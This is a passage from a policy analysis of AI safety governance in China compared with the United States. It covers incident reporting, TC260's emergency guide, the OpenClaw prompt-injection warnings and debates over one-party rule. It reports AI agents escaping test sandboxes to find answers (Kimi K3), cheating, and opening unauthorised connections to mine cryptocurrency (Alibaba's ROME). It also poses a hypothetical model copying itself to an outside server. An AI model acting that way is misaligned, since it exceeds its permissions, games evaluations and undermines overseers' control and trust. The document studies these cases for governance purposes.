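Direct talks with Washington may do more to reduce CnAISDA's role. Xinhua's *Urgent* (2026) reports that the Chinese and American governments agreed in September 2026 on an AI dialogue and a channel for reporting incidents. Each side can now raise AI risks with the other without going through a network of academics. But the governments will still need people who understand the models, and CnAISDA's members employ many of China's best-qualified experts.

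### For show or a foothold

On a sceptical reading, CnAISDA exists to make China look responsible. Its founders launched it in Paris with an English-only website, and its best-known events have taken place at international gatherings. It has represented China without imposing any test or delay on a Chinese developer. Lee (2026), in *Is China Having an AI Safety Debate?*, adds that China's frontier-risk experts seem to have far less institutional authority than its security and industrial bureaucracies. In Shanghai, contacts close to the regulators told Alvin Wang Graylin, a contributor to the same collection as Triolo, that "safety" in practice meant security and control of information.

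The opposing view is that CnAISDA gives people who fear an AI catastrophe a foothold in the Chinese system. Singer and colleagues see it as a victory for experts who had warned of such risks for years. These experts can represent CnAISDA abroad, learn how foreign institutes test models, and bring the methods back to China. If an accident frightened the leadership, officials would already know which experts to consult.

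Both readings can be true, because the government and the experts may want different things from CnAISDA. It is harder to tell whether the association has given the experts any influence they would not have had without it. Xue was already advising the State Council before CnAISDA existed, and Yao was already one of China's most honoured scientists.

Singer and colleagues thought Xi's remarks at the Politburo's April 2025 session on AI might show CnAISDA's influence. Xi spoke two months after the group's launch and mentioned early warning of risks, which its founders had also proposed. But the leadership was already interested in AI safety, since the Third Plenum had called for oversight seven months before the launch. Zheng Nanning, the expert who briefed the Politburo in April, is a former president of Xi'an Jiaotong University, which is not a member of CnAISDA. That July, he warned publicly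 that self-improving AI could exceed human control. Chinese leaders can evidently hear from people with such concerns without CnAISDA's help.

More conferences and joint statements wouldn't help settle the question, since they are likely under either reading. A budget and permanent staff would be somewhat better evidence of a foothold, particularly if the staff worked on domestic problems and published in Chinese. Access to unreleased models would be stronger evidence, because developers would have to give up some secrecy. Publishing bad results for a named Chinese model from a joint test with a foreign institute would also be stronger evidence, because a body that existed for show should protect Chinese companies from that embarrassment.

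The incident channel with the United States is another test of how much influence CnAISDA's experts have. In mid-November 2026, public statements still did not say who would staff it, according to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026). If China gave CnAISDA's experts a formal role in assessing alerts, their advice could affect decisions in an emergency. If only diplomats and security officials ran the channel, that would suggest the government values these experts mainly for their role at conferences.

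New legislation could be even more revealing. 凤凰网's *中国给AI装上“安全阀”* (2026) reports that on 3 November 2026 Wang Ruomeng, a deputy department head at the NDRC, promised faster AI legislation and safety standards for the whole life of an AI system. If the law let CnAISDA's members examine frontier models before release and report dangerous ones to a regulator with the power to stop them, the experts would gain real authority, even if CnAISDA never hired anyone. The sceptical reading would become considerably more likely if they were given only an advisory role while officials continued to send them to meetings abroad.

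## Reporting of incidents and room for warnings

The operators at Chernobyl never learned why a reactor of the same type had failed at Leningrad 11 years earlier. Written rules are weak evidence of whether people pass on bad news, because a company can have a reporting procedure that nobody dares to use.

A developer whose model misbehaves can report it to the state, where a regulator can order the company to stop. It can also tell the public, so that users can protect themselves, or share the details with other developers, who can look for the same fault in their own models. A country may handle one kind of reporting well and the others badly. Soviet leaders, for example, knew much more about the causes of Chernobyl than their delegation told the IAEA.

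### Duties to report

Most of the reports that Chinese companies must make go to the state. The Interim Measures require a provider that discovers illegal content to tell the authorities. The CAC's general measures on cybersecurity incidents, in force since November 2025, give most network operators at most four hours to report a serious incident. Under rules from 2021, a company that learns of a security flaw in its own product has two days to tell MIIT.

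These general rules deal with problems such as hacking, outages and leaks. A model that deceives its testers in a laboratory doesn't clearly count as a security incident or a product flaw, so its developer could conclude that there was nothing to report.

Companies have narrower duties to the public. They generally have to tell people whose personal data has leaked and customers whose software needs repair, but they can do this without publishing an account of what went wrong. In guidance from August 2026, the authorities advised individual users to get AI services through legitimate channels and warned them that chatbots make things up, according to USITO's *TC260 Released Cybersecurity Standard Practice Guideline*.

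The 2021 rules both help and limit sharing among developers. They encourage anyone who finds a flaw to tell the product's maker, but they restrict early publication and forbid sharing undisclosed flaws with foreign organisations other than the maker. In November 2021 an Alibaba Cloud engineer found a severe flaw in Log4j, software used worldwide, and told the American foundation that maintains it. The next month MIIT suspended a cybersecurity partnership with Alibaba Cloud for six months because the company had not promptly told the ministry. The engineer had done the right thing for the software's users, but the penalty gave other companies a strong reason to report flaws to the ministry early.

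### TC260's guide to emergencies

On 22 September 2025, TC260 released a guide to emergency response for generative AI services. According to Digital Policy Alert, TC260 had given the public only two weeks to comment on the draft in December 2024. The guide is a technical document with no legal force of its own.

MLex's *China issues emergency-response guidelines for AI-service security incidents* (2025) counts ten categories of incident. Concordia AI sorts them into three broader types:

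- content security incidents, in which a model produces harmful or illegal information
- data security incidents, such as leaks, tampering and poisoned training data
- cyberattacks, such as tampering with a model or overloading a service until it fails

A company grades an incident by the importance of the services and data affected, the business losses and the harm to society. The four levels, from most to least severe, are "especially major", "major", "significant" and "general". Large-scale AI misinformation that threatens national security is an example of an especially major incident, and a mass leak of sensitive personal data is an example of a major one.

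The guide tells companies to prepare by setting up response teams, holding drills and deciding in advance who alerts whom. They should also monitor their models' inputs and outputs. In an emergency, they should contain the problem, if necessary by suspending the service or retraining the model, and notify regulators if the incident is significant. Afterwards, they should audit the incident and share what they have learned. As written, this last step comes close to Reason's learning culture.

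The guide has very little on frontier risk. Its examples of content incidents include a model that shares techniques for hacking or stealing data. Concordia AI found no reference to other dangerous misuse, such as help with biological weapons, or to loss of control. Trivium China's *TC260 releases genAI content control standard* (2025) emphasizes content in its title but mentions that the guide also covers cyberattacks.

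The grading system would also work badly for near misses. Suppose that during a test a model copies itself to an outside server, and an engineer notices and deletes the copy. No important service fails, the company loses almost nothing and society suffers no harm. The incident is minor by all three measures, so the company might never report it, even though it would be one of the most important things a regulator or another developer could hear about that year.

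Concordia AI is more optimistic and expects the guide to build habits and channels that companies could later use for frontier risks. That is plausible, since a company that has practised suspending a chatbot over leaked data will be quicker to suspend one that helps with a pathogen. TC260 could also fix the grading by adding potential harm as a measure.

China is also promoting this kind of work abroad. MIIT is one of the sources of *2nd Revised baseline text for X.sim-genAI* (2026), in which the ITU, the United Nations agency for telecommunications, drafts international guidelines on managing security incidents at generative AI services.

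### The OpenClaw warnings

OpenClaw is an AI agent that can use other programs and act on a person's files and accounts. When it spread through China in early 2026, the authorities warned the public repeatedly. Concordia AI describes what they did:

- On 5 February, MIIT's vulnerability database warned of "relatively high security risks" in some versions.
- In mid-March, CNCERT warned that web pages could contain hidden instructions that trick the agent into leaking data. It also warned of malicious plug-ins and of the agent misunderstanding its user.
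- A week later, the Ministry of State Security published a "Safe Lobster Farming Manual", named after the lobster in OpenClaw's logo. It warned that the agent could spread misinformation.
- CNCERT then wrote separate guidance for ordinary users, businesses, cloud providers and developers.
- TC260 drafted a practice guide that covers everything from installing the agent to removing it.
- AIIA tested the security of cloud providers and collected examples of good practice from them.

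The warnings, which government agencies wrote, went viral. The manual's title passed a million views on the social network Xiaohongshu, and WeChat users forwarded a People's Daily report on CNCERT's warning more than 100,000 times. The warnings are an exception to the pattern that Kevin Xu, the founder of an American technology hedge fund, described to AFP. He said AI safety issues don't "get litigated or go viral in public in China", according to Hürriyet Daily News' *AI ‘warning shots’ focus Beijing on national security risks*.

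CNCERT's warning came more than a month after the ministry's, which was slow given how fast the software was spreading. Otherwise the response was competent. Each body did what it was good at, and AIIA sensibly concentrated on cloud providers, because a few companies could protect many users.

This was also an easy case. An Austrian programmer created OpenClaw, so the agencies could criticise it without embarrassing a Chinese developer, although Chinese cloud companies had some business to lose. Most of the dangers were of a kind that CNCERT handles routinely. The agencies also didn't need anyone to admit to a hidden problem, because OpenClaw's code is public, and researchers from CAICT and two Chinese universities disclosed one flaw along with a repair. The response is good evidence that Chinese agencies can warn the public about a known danger, but little evidence of whether they would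 hear about one known only to a Chinese developer.

### Silence over Kimi K3

In August 2026 Frontier Security, an American company, reported that Moonshot's Kimi K3 had got round the limits of a test environment and looked up the answers. The company had run the test with free software published by Britain's AI Security Institute. Many news reports wrongly described the incident as an escape from a test environment of the institute, which did not run the test. The institute called the company's claims "inaccurate and irresponsible" and blamed the way Frontier Security had set up the software. Frontier Security replied that it had used the default settings.

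Two weeks earlier, NIST had published *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), a joint assessment by the British institute and the American testing centre. It found that Kimi K3 was much worse at hacking than the best American models, though it completed an entire attack on a simulated company network in one of ten attempts.

Moonshot declined to comment on the Frontier Security finding, according to *Kimi K3“越狱”，跑到GitHub“抄答案”！是失控还是测试有漏洞？* (2026) in the Chinese business newspaper 每日经济新闻. In July, however, one of its managers had publicly answered claims that Kimi K3 was copied from other companies' models, Southern Metropolis Daily reported. That accusation may have been more urgent to answer because it threatened Moonshot's reputation for original work.

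No Chinese regulator or central state media outlet is known to have commented on the finding. The CAC may have questioned Moonshot privately. In its Framework 3.0 in September, TC260 described models that broke out of test environments, but it didn't name them, so readers can't tell whether Kimi K3 was among them.

Other Chinese media covered the story openly. The day after the finding became public, 衡宇 (2026) joked in *Kimi K3也失控了…学霸AI逃离沙箱只为找答案* that the model was like a top student who breaks out just to find the answers, but also reported the criticism of Moonshot's safeguards. The article in 每日经济新闻 stressed that Chinese models were worse at hacking than American ones, and quoted Wang Tiezhen, a former regional head at Hugging Face, who wanted independent audits of developers. Censors evidently did not forbid coverage of an escape by a Chinese model.

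The American companies OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta, by contrast, all disclosed that their models had escaped from tests. Anthropic had checked more than 140,000 cybersecurity evaluations for such incidents, 衡宇 reports. Members of Congress then wrote to OpenAI and Anthropic to demand explanations. Moonshot is not known to have published a review like Anthropic's. But the American models had broken into other organisations' systems, and the victims could have exposed the incidents if the companies had stayed silent. Moonshot had less to explain because Kimi K3 attacked nobody.

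### Incidents that developers reported themselves

Moonshot had published some bad news before Frontier Security did. Its researchers wrote in a technical report on 27 July that more capable agents explore their surroundings more aggressively and may try to cheat. In early experiments, unexpected actions by agents had repeatedly crashed the systems they ran on. Moonshot moved its agents into more strongly isolated environments and explained the change in the report.

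Alibaba researchers disclosed a more serious incident in *Let It Flow* (2025), a paper on training an agent called ROME. They reported that the agent, without being asked, had opened an unauthorised connection to an outside computer and used the company's processors to mine cryptocurrency. They found out because Alibaba's firewall raised an alarm.

Both companies reported these events in technical papers, where other developers are likely to read them. The papers are good evidence that Chinese engineers can publish embarrassing facts about their own models. This kind of sharing is useful, but it depends on what researchers find interesting. A team that wants to explain a better training environment has a reason to describe the failures of the old one. The same team may have strong reasons to keep quiet if its model resists shutdown just before a launch.

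### Scientists who warn in public

Senior Chinese scientists speak about extreme risks with little sign of official displeasure. Andrew Yao and Zeng Yi have kept their positions after warning that AI could wipe out humanity. In a lecture published in March 2026, the former Baidu president Zhang Ya-Qin said the threat of people misusing AI for chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons had risen from "low" to "medium". He also warned that deception by models was becoming more prominent.

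Similar warnings come from the security establishment. In an interview, Li Yan, who directs technology and cybersecurity research at a leading national security think tank, named two global dangers, loss of control over self-learning AI and misjudgment between great powers. She also sharply criticised American policy.

Experts' warnings seem to have had some effect. A speaker in ChinaTalk's *Xi-Trump to talk AI Safety, Huh?* says groups in China raised AI safety issues and got some attention from the leadership, which had put the subject on the agenda without deciding its position. Unlike most engineers, these experts are prominent enough to be heard and have secure careers outside the companies that build the models.

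What speakers ask for probably matters too. A scientist who calls for more research, state oversight or cooperation through the United Nations is close to official policy. Calling for a slowdown is more awkward. The Straits Times reported in September 2026 that the state newspaper Global Times had attacked Anthropic's calls to slow AI as a "Cold War" tactic. A Chinese researcher who made the same proposal would risk appearing to support American strategy. President Trump also dismissed the idea of a slowdown, and said he wanted to keep America's lead over China.

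### Company staff, whistleblowers and censorship

Some people at Chinese companies have spoken publicly about severe risks. In a 2025 article in Science, Fu Hongyu of Alibaba, Wu Shaoqing of DeepSeek and their co-authors acknowledged possible "extreme risks" from misuse of open-source models and asked Chinese developers to be "more transparent and evidence-based" about the safety of their frontier systems. CISS, a security research centre at Tsinghua University, writes that DeepSeek's chief executive, Liang Wenfeng, and Zhipu's founder, Tang Jie, have publicly discussed safety evaluation and very advanced AI.

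These statements don't accuse an employer of anything. In September 2026 an Anthropic researcher resigned and posted a warning about the existential threat from self-improving AI, which started a worldwide debate. It is unclear whether anyone at a Chinese laboratory has done the same.

AI workers who report problems also have uncertain legal protection. China's Cybersecurity Law lets anyone report conduct that endangers network security, and the agency that receives the report must keep the person's details confidential. This could protect an engineer who told the CAC about a concealed data leak. It is much less clear that the law would protect an engineer who reported a model for deceiving its testers, which may break no network security rule, or one who went to a newspaper. It has not been established whether any other Chinese law gives AI workers stronger protection.

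It is also unclear whether censors remove warnings about AI catastrophe. HRIC (2026), a human rights organisation, points to extensive political controls on generative AI in China, but restrictions on what chatbots may write aren't evidence that officials suppress people's warnings about AI. The coverage of Kimi K3 and the scientists' speeches suggest that general discussion of loss of control is allowed. A harder test would be whether people can criticise a particular official or ministry for ignoring a danger.

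Silence from company staff is therefore weak evidence of fear, since they may be working on other problems. Geopolitechs' *Is Mythos Restarting U.S.-China AI Safety Dialogue?* reports that Chinese discussion still centres on practical matters such as chip restrictions, filing and copyright. Brian Tse, Concordia AI's chief executive, told AFP that Beijing sees AI as "something closer to electricity or the automobile", and many engineers may agree. Those who are worried may raise their concerns with their managers, or keep quiet to protect their jobs or shares, as employees in any country might.

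For the same reasons, silence is weak evidence that engineers are satisfied. An outsider can't tell an engineer who has nothing to report from one who has decided that speaking out is too dangerous.

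## Whether one-party rule explains the pattern

Chinese regulators control what chatbots output much more strictly than what frontier models could help people do. The table compares these two kinds of control as of early December 2026.

| | Content security | Frontier risk |
|---|---|---|
| Legal force | Binding regulation, plus a standard that officials use in filing | Voluntary frameworks and company pledges |
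| Trigger | Offering the mainland public a service that could sway opinion | None; developers and testers decide |
| Tester | The company, then provincial and national regulators | The company, research institutes or Concordia AI |
| Pass mark | 90% of answers free of the listed risks | None in any national standard |
| Penalty | No permission to launch; suspension afterwards | None specific to these risks |
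| Publication | Names of filed services, but no scores | Some technical reports; CAICT mostly withholds models' names |

China requires every chatbot to repeat the ruling party's version of history, but it has no binding tests for help with weapons, hacking or loss of control. The same state is dealing with the same companies in both cases, so a general inability to regulate AI can't explain the difference. One-party rule clearly explains the censorship, since courts and voters in a democracy would make it very hard for a government to impose. The disagreement is over why China doesn't have the binding tests.

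### Party survival and the neglect of other hazards

Bill Drexel and Hannah Kelley, then at the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, thought the danger of AI accidents was greatest in China and blamed the political system in *China Is Flirting With AI Catastrophe* (Foreign Affairs, 2023). They argued that censors suppress news of disasters, so the public can't demand change and businesses grow careless, a condition they called "disaster amnesia". The party's plan to lead the world in AI by 2030 encourages haste. Officials also hide bad news from their superiors to protect their careers, which lets small failures grow into large ones. AI had not yet caused a crisis in China, so Drexel and Kelley used evidence from outside AI, such as the cover-ups of SARS and of HIV in donated blood.

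Later CNAS work reached similar conclusions. *Catalyzing Crisis* (2024), by Drexel and Caleb Withers, describes an "outsized likelihood" of AI catastrophes originating in China. In *Promethean Rivalry* (2025), Drexel writes that China's "deficient safety culture, despite the government's regulations" probably created more risk than any weakness in diplomacy or industry forums.

In *Red Lines*, also for CNAS, Remler (2026) is more worried about deliberate use than about accidents. Remler thinks the worst risks come from a party that tolerates no independent centres of power and treats AI as a tool of statecraft. Drexel and Kelley describe leaders who lose control of events because nobody tells them the truth. Remler, by contrast, describes a system of control so strong that the party can spread AI widely without fear. A state could be good at commanding companies and bad at learning from them,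 but evidence for one weakness isn't evidence for the other.

Together, these writers suggest that the country neglects hazards that don't threaten the party because party leaders care most about staying in power, agencies and companies adopt the leaders' priorities, and nobody independent can object.

There is strong evidence that leaders put the party's survival first, including the state security minister's list of AI risks. But that priority also gives them reasons to fear frontier AI. A party that tolerates no rival should be especially unwilling to accept software that does not follow its orders. Hengesbaugh, in *Why runaway AI development does not serve China's interests*, thinks China has its own reasons to want stronger governance. Thorbecke sees Xi's interest in maintaining order as an opportunity, though a narrowing one, for talks on reducing risk. Kendra Schaefer of the consultancy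 Trivium China, writing for Sinica Podcast, concluded from Xi's July 2026 speech that Beijing ranks stability ahead of short-term gains. She thought this helped explain its willingness to slow model releases. Leaders who care solely about the party's survival would therefore neglect frontier risk only if they thought it was remote or exaggerated.

The best evidence that companies adopt official priorities comes from Graylin's findings at the World AI Conference in July 2026. He found that Chinese frontier laboratories generally treat safety as a legal obligation rather than a research priority of their own. They mostly work on controlling content because that is mostly what regulators ask for. They paid little attention to biological, chemical or nuclear misuse, and loss of control was largely absent from their priorities.

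But Graylin relied on conversations with unnamed contacts, and Paul Triolo had a different impression of the same conference. Triolo thought Chinese thinking on safety had changed a great deal in a year. He recounted a leading safety researcher's joke that Xi's remarks on the subject "could have been written by me". Both men may be right about the people they met, since Graylin reported what regulators and developers were doing, while Triolo concentrated on the institutes that evaluate models.

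Remler goes further than Graylin and calls China's AI governance framework "an instrument of political control". TC260's 2025 framework is some evidence for this because it lists "challenges to existing social order" among its safety risks, though it also made preventing loss of control one of its principles. Remler's description fits the binding rules well but leaves out much of the voluntary guidance.

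China restricts independent criticism. The Human Rights Foundation (2026), an American advocacy group, writes that China has systematically silenced journalists, labour advocates and human rights lawyers who challenge harms from AI. Scientists can still warn about extreme risks, and Concordia AI can publish bad results for a named model. But China seems to have nobody who could sue a regulator or campaign against a minister for ignoring a danger. That gap would matter most if companies reported a serious problem and officials did nothing.

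The claim that China neglects frontier risk is harder to defend now than it was in 2023. Matt Sheehan of the Carnegie Endowment wrote in August 2024 that Chinese views on AI safety had shifted significantly in two years, as concern spread from leading scientists to top policy circles. In *Nathan Goes to China*, an account of a visit, the American podcast The Cognitive Revolution reported that Chinese safety papers in Concordia AI's database rose from a couple a month in 2023 to 50–60 a month by mid-2026. Chinese AI research as a whole was probably growing too, and a count of papers doesn't measure their quality. Still, an increase of more than tenfold is hard to reconcile with general neglect.

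*Promising Signals on AI Governance from China* (2026) collects official Chinese statements about the risks of AI. Its publisher, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), is an American nonprofit that regards superhuman AI as a threat to human survival. In 2023, China's ambassador to the United Nations said people should be able to "press the stop button at critical moments". In January 2025, Vice Premier Ding Xuexiang warned at Davos that reckless competition between countries could become a "gray rhino", an obvious danger that everyone ignores. These statements make it hard to argue that Chinese officials are unfamiliar with the idea of losing control of AI. But MIRI chose them because they were promising, officials made them at international meetings or in diplomatic documents, and none of them requires developers to do anything.

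Drexel and Kelley also pointed to public opinion. In a 2022 Ipsos survey, nearly four in five Chinese respondents said AI's benefits outweighed its risks, compared with 35% of Americans. But US law doesn't require weapons-risk tests of frontier models either, so public worry doesn't reliably produce strict rules. Censorship of past disasters may therefore explain Chinese optimism without explaining why China lacks such tests.

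Brian Tse, Concordia AI's chief executive, objects to how Americans use the argument. In *China Is Taking AI Safety Seriously. So Must the U.S.* (2025), an opinion article for Time, he criticises people in Washington and the technology industry who reason that China doesn't care about safety, so America needn't either. He thinks this reasoning provides an excuse for a reckless race. *Safety Co-Option and Compromised National Security* (2025) makes a similar complaint and cites Drexel and Kelley's article as an example of the arms-race reasoning that people use to justify dropping established risk thresholds.

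The complaint seems unfair to the 2023 article, in which Drexel and Kelley warned that the United States also faced a high risk of damaging failures and urged American companies and officials to do more about safety. It fits Drexel's 2025 report better, which recommended that America extend its lead over China and talk less about risks abroad. Either way, people can draw a bad policy from an accurate description of China, so we can't tell from the complaint whether Drexel and Kelley were right.

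### Turning the censorship system to frontier risk

One-party rule might instead make it easier to impose safety requirements. China already makes companies test public chatbots and submit them to officials before launch, which Tse discusses in an interview for The Cognitive Revolution's *Chinese AI*. In principle, officials could keep this procedure and change the test questions.

A deputy head of American studies at the China Institutes of Contemporary International Relations, a state think tank, proposed in an essay for the news site Huanqiu (2026) that regulators shift their attention from "content review" to "capability authorisation". Companies would assess their own models, third parties would check the results, and regulators would make spot checks. Developers would have to file the most important models with regulators. A developer whose model crossed a capability threshold and could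 affect national security would publish a standardised safety report. Models that could help with biological weapons or attacks on critical infrastructure would face stricter conditions. Users of high-risk models would need permission, proof of identity and a stated purpose.

The essay is only one scholar's opinion, but the plan would require few new institutions or procedures. In 2023, the CAC finalized a regulation on generative AI about three months after releasing the draft. To carry out the plan, the CAC would have to replace the current trigger and extend the rules to research and internal use.

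Some of the necessary skills already exist. Companies know how to write test questions, keep records and submit a model for inspection, and officials know how to refuse approval. Cybersecurity is the easiest area to add because several of the bodies leading TC260's AI safety group already have people who can judge whether an attack program works.

Biology and chemistry would be harder to test. An official can recognise a forbidden opinion about Taiwan by reading it, but needs specialist training to judge whether a laboratory procedure would produce a pathogen. The regulator would also have to keep the test questions secret, because good questions about nerve agents could be useful to a criminal.

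Loss of control would probably come last. The Huanqiu author complains that international discussion focuses too much on whether models have "autonomous consciousness" and underestimates deliberate misuse. Graylin similarly expects Chinese officials to be more open to cooperating against criminals and terrorists than to proposals about AI escaping human control.

Chinese developers' experience with censorship hasn't made their models safe in other ways. Remler reports that agents built on DeepSeek's models were 12 times more likely than their American counterparts to follow malicious instructions. That figure covers only one company, which has since released safer models. Still, DeepSeek had to train its public chatbot to avoid forbidden subjects, and that training evidently did little to stop agents built on its models from obeying an attacker.

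Incentives are a bigger obstacle than skills. If an official approves a chatbot that insults the leadership, a screenshot can reach that official's superiors within hours. An official who approves a model with a small chance of helping someone make a weapon will probably never hear about it again. Graylin reports that local leaders are assessed on jobs, growth in business and tax revenue, innovation, and social stability. Delaying a model could immediately hurt the first three, and no one would see the benefit to stability because the disaster would not have happened.

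The central government could change these incentives by punishing officials who approve dangerous models. But officials might then try to avoid blame by demanding paperwork from everyone or by not looking closely at test results.

Censorship could also crowd out work on frontier risk. A laboratory has a limited number of safety engineers, and the law gives it a strong reason to assign them to content first. Developers told Graylin that they found the existing rules burdensome. Because *anquan* covers both content and frontier risk, a manager can truthfully claim to have a large safety team even if it never tests for dangerous capabilities. However, ByteDance set up a frontier safety department while subject to all the content rules, and Zhipu has delayed a release over its model's hacking ability. Nobody has published figures on how Chinese laboratories divide their safety staff, so crowding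 out is plausible but unconfirmed.

Even a strong state tends to bargain with its industry. AI Safety in China found that the final rules on AI companions dropped requirements that companies would have struggled to meet at scale. A democratic government can evidently restrict a model quickly too when it sees a threat to national security. According to Asia Society, the American government had used export law by June 2026 to bar foreign nationals from Anthropic's Fable 5, because it was concerned that foreign adversaries and others could bypass the model's safeguards. China's filing system would make frontier tests easier to introduce, but the country's leaders would first have to want them enough to accept delays.

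### Growth, scarce chips, a late start and rival ministries

Economic priorities, rather than one-party rule, could explain the missing tests. Kristy Loke, writing in the same collection as Graylin, says that Beijing has tried since 2023 to promote both governance and development. She reports that the State Council encouraged regulators to identify new risks, keep prohibitions narrow and avoid discouraging well-meaning innovators, which is advice many democratic governments would also give.

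The pursuit of economic growth explains China's weak rules on frontier risk better than it explains the strict rules on content, since those also cost companies money. The government accepts that cost to keep political control but has not yet accepted a similar cost for frontier safety. Economic and political motives are also hard to separate, because the party relies on rising living standards for much of its public support. A local official who approves a model quickly may be serving the economy, the party and his own career at once.

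Chinese developers often mention the shortage of computing power. Practitioners told Graylin that Huawei's AI chips are roughly two generations behind the best international ones, and that most frontier training still depends on advanced foreign chips that companies access through partners abroad. Several argued that American export controls make AI more dangerous, because a laboratory short of chips is more likely to skimp on testing.

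A shortage of chips could plausibly explain a lack of expensive tests, such as running thousands of agents through long tasks. But the developers who make this argument also want more chips, and they could use them to train more powerful models instead of testing the ones they have. Writing down which test results would stop a release requires almost no computing power, so the shortage doesn't explain why no commercial Chinese developer is known to have published a complete framework that does this.

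A newsletter author named Joe suggests in the subtitle of *Interview with Drexel and Kelley on Chinese AI* that chip restrictions may instead make an AI disaster less likely. Both effects could be real, since a chip shortage could leave China with less capable and less carefully tested models. Which effect is larger depends on how much testing Chinese developers would do if they had the chips, and nobody outside the companies knows that.

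A late start is a better explanation. Eric Xu, Huawei's rotating chairman, wondered whether Chinese AI was advanced enough to encounter the risks that American companies were debating. Thorbecke reports that he suggested Chinese developers might need to speed up so that they could "also feel the risks". This is perverse safety advice, but being behind may well be why Chinese companies worry less.

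A developer that is catching up may neglect frontier safety in any political system. Zhipu held back a model's weights in August 2026, when its models were approaching the American frontier in hacking. Moonshot restricted a model and ByteDance set up its safety department two months later. The companies took these steps as their models improved, with no change in one-party rule. France's Mistral, which is also behind the frontier, came last in the Future of Life Institute's July 2026 grades, below all three Chinese companies.

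A late start can't be the whole explanation. Thorbecke cites Zilan Qian of the Oxford China Policy Lab, who argues that China is further along in self-improving AI than many Westerners realise, and that they miss this partly because Chinese researchers describe it in different terms. Drexel and Kelley pointed out that a country can also reach dangerous capabilities by modifying other people's models. American companies published safety frameworks before their agents had broken into anyone's systems, so developers can prepare for accidents before one happens.

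Drexel and Kelley base their argument partly on the claim that ambitious challengers often accept more risk than established leaders do. If that is true, some of the recklessness they feared would come from China's position in the race, and a democratic challenger might behave the same way.

Rivalry between ministries also contributes to the gap. Triolo sees overlapping responsibilities as normal for China, which has governed semiconductors, quantum technology and biotechnology in much the same way. But the party gave one agency clear authority over chatbot content, even though other ministries had an interest in it. Leaders can settle these disputes when a subject matters enough to them. The continued confusion over who is responsible for frontier risk may therefore be a result of the subject's low priority as well as a cause of weak regulation.

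### The United States in late 2026

American law does not require frontier models to pass a safety test before release either. Asia Society found that, as of June 2026, the federal government had practically no power to monitor frontier models, evaluate them or control their release. The Geneva Centre for Security Policy's *The U.S. And China Agree On Almost Nothing Except AI’s Deadliest Risks* describes Congress and a dozen state legislatures as still debating thresholds and reporting rules.

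California has gone further than Congress. Its Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, signed in September 2025, requires the largest developers to publish a safety framework and report critical safety incidents to the state. It also protects employees who warn of catastrophic risks. The act doesn't let California block a model's release, but it covers the frontier hazards that China's binding rules mostly leave out.

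A US executive order of June 2026 created a process for assessing models with advanced hacking abilities. Developers can give the government up to 30 days' access before release, and security agencies will test the models against a secret benchmark. Asia Society describes the process as voluntary, contested and incomplete. The process also concentrates on cyberattacks, so it has some of the same gaps as China's approach, which is likely to expand from cybersecurity to other risks.

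American developers do more voluntarily. OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft, Google DeepMind and xAI have all agreed to let CAISI, the US government's AI testing centre, evaluate their advanced models. Since April 2024, the US agency responsible for nuclear weapons has also tested Anthropic's models in a top secret environment to see whether they could help with nuclear or radiological weapons. The agency and Anthropic developed a filter for dangerous nuclear questions and are sharing the method with other developers. In China, CAICT and Concordia AI have published tests that cover many of the same subjects as CAISI's. There is no public evidence of a similar classified programme there, but such work would probably be secret too.

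Permanent outside monitors also have more support in America than in China. The Straits Times reports that Anthropic has called for independent monitors inside AI companies, while China has proposed nothing similar. Chinese standards do let companies commission outside assessments, and they allow for outside audits of open models.

American testers also face political pressure. In April 2026 the White House pushed out CAISI's new head, Collin Burns, four days after he started, because he had worked at Anthropic. In June, officials reportedly told CAISI to stop publishing its evaluations while the government carried out the executive order. The centre had published its assessment of Kimi K3 by August, but these interventions show that political leaders in a democracy can also silence a technical agency or choose its staff for political reasons. One difference is that Americans soon learned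 about both.

The American public also learned about many of its companies' failures. Hugging Face disclosed the July intrusion itself, Anthropic reported its own models' break-ins, and Anthropic's prospectus for investors mentioned existential dangers. A researcher's resignation and letters from Congress added to the pressure. In China, the public learned of failures mainly from developers' technical papers, Concordia AI's tests and an American company's report on Kimi K3. The difference matters because a company that wants to hide a failure has fewer groups to worry about in China than in the United States, where victims, employees, politicians and journalists may all expose it.

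The number of known failures is a poor measure of how many there were. Suppose that developers in each country have ten serious incidents a year, but the public hears of six in America and two in China. Someone who counted news reports would wrongly conclude that American developers were three times as careless. Two reports from China could mean two incidents if the public hears about all of them, or about 20 if it hears about only one in ten.

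Without knowing how often each country discovers and discloses its failures, we can't tell which of these cases is closest to the truth. Open societies will usually look worse than they are, because more of their failures become public. Some of the American incidents may also reflect more capable models or more frequent testing. The low Chinese count isn't evidence of either safety or hidden disasters.

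### What a comparison of two countries can't prove

China and the United States differ in much more than their political systems. American developers have better chips and more capable models, Chinese companies release the weights of more of their best models, and the two governments divide responsibility for technology in different ways. If the countries handle frontier risk differently, any of these could be the reason. A comparison of one authoritarian country with one democracy cannot hold the other differences constant.

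Comparing more countries would help test whether one-party rule explains the pattern, though few build frontier models. GCSP notes that China and the United Arab Emirates have published frameworks for frontier risk, while Brazil and South Korea have passed AI laws. The European Union and India have also issued guidance, so these examples don't show that authoritarian states prefer guidance and democracies prefer law. Laws on discrimination or labelling are weak evidence of how a country treats catastrophic risk. Each country would need the same comparison as in the table above, between the hazards its leaders care about most and those that experts consider most severe.

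Changes within a single country are more informative, because its political system stays roughly the same. A speaker on ChinaTalk recalled that the Biden administration pushed to put AI safety on the agenda with Beijing and at first received "a cold shoulder". China later became more willing to talk. The Trump administration at first dismissed AI safety entirely, then agreed to a dialogue on it. Each government reversed its position within a few years under the same political system, so the system can't be the main reason for those changes. Singer and colleagues at the Carnegie Endowment also found that concern about frontier AI could spread between very different political systems.

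One-party rule may matter more after a serious accident than before one. Drexel and Kelley mainly argued that Beijing would handle an AI crisis disastrously because officials would hide the early signs. China's quick public warnings about OpenClaw are slight evidence against this, but issuing them did not require anyone in the government to admit a mistake. A much better test would be an accident for which a Chinese agency was to blame, for instance because it had approved the model, but no such accident is publicly known.
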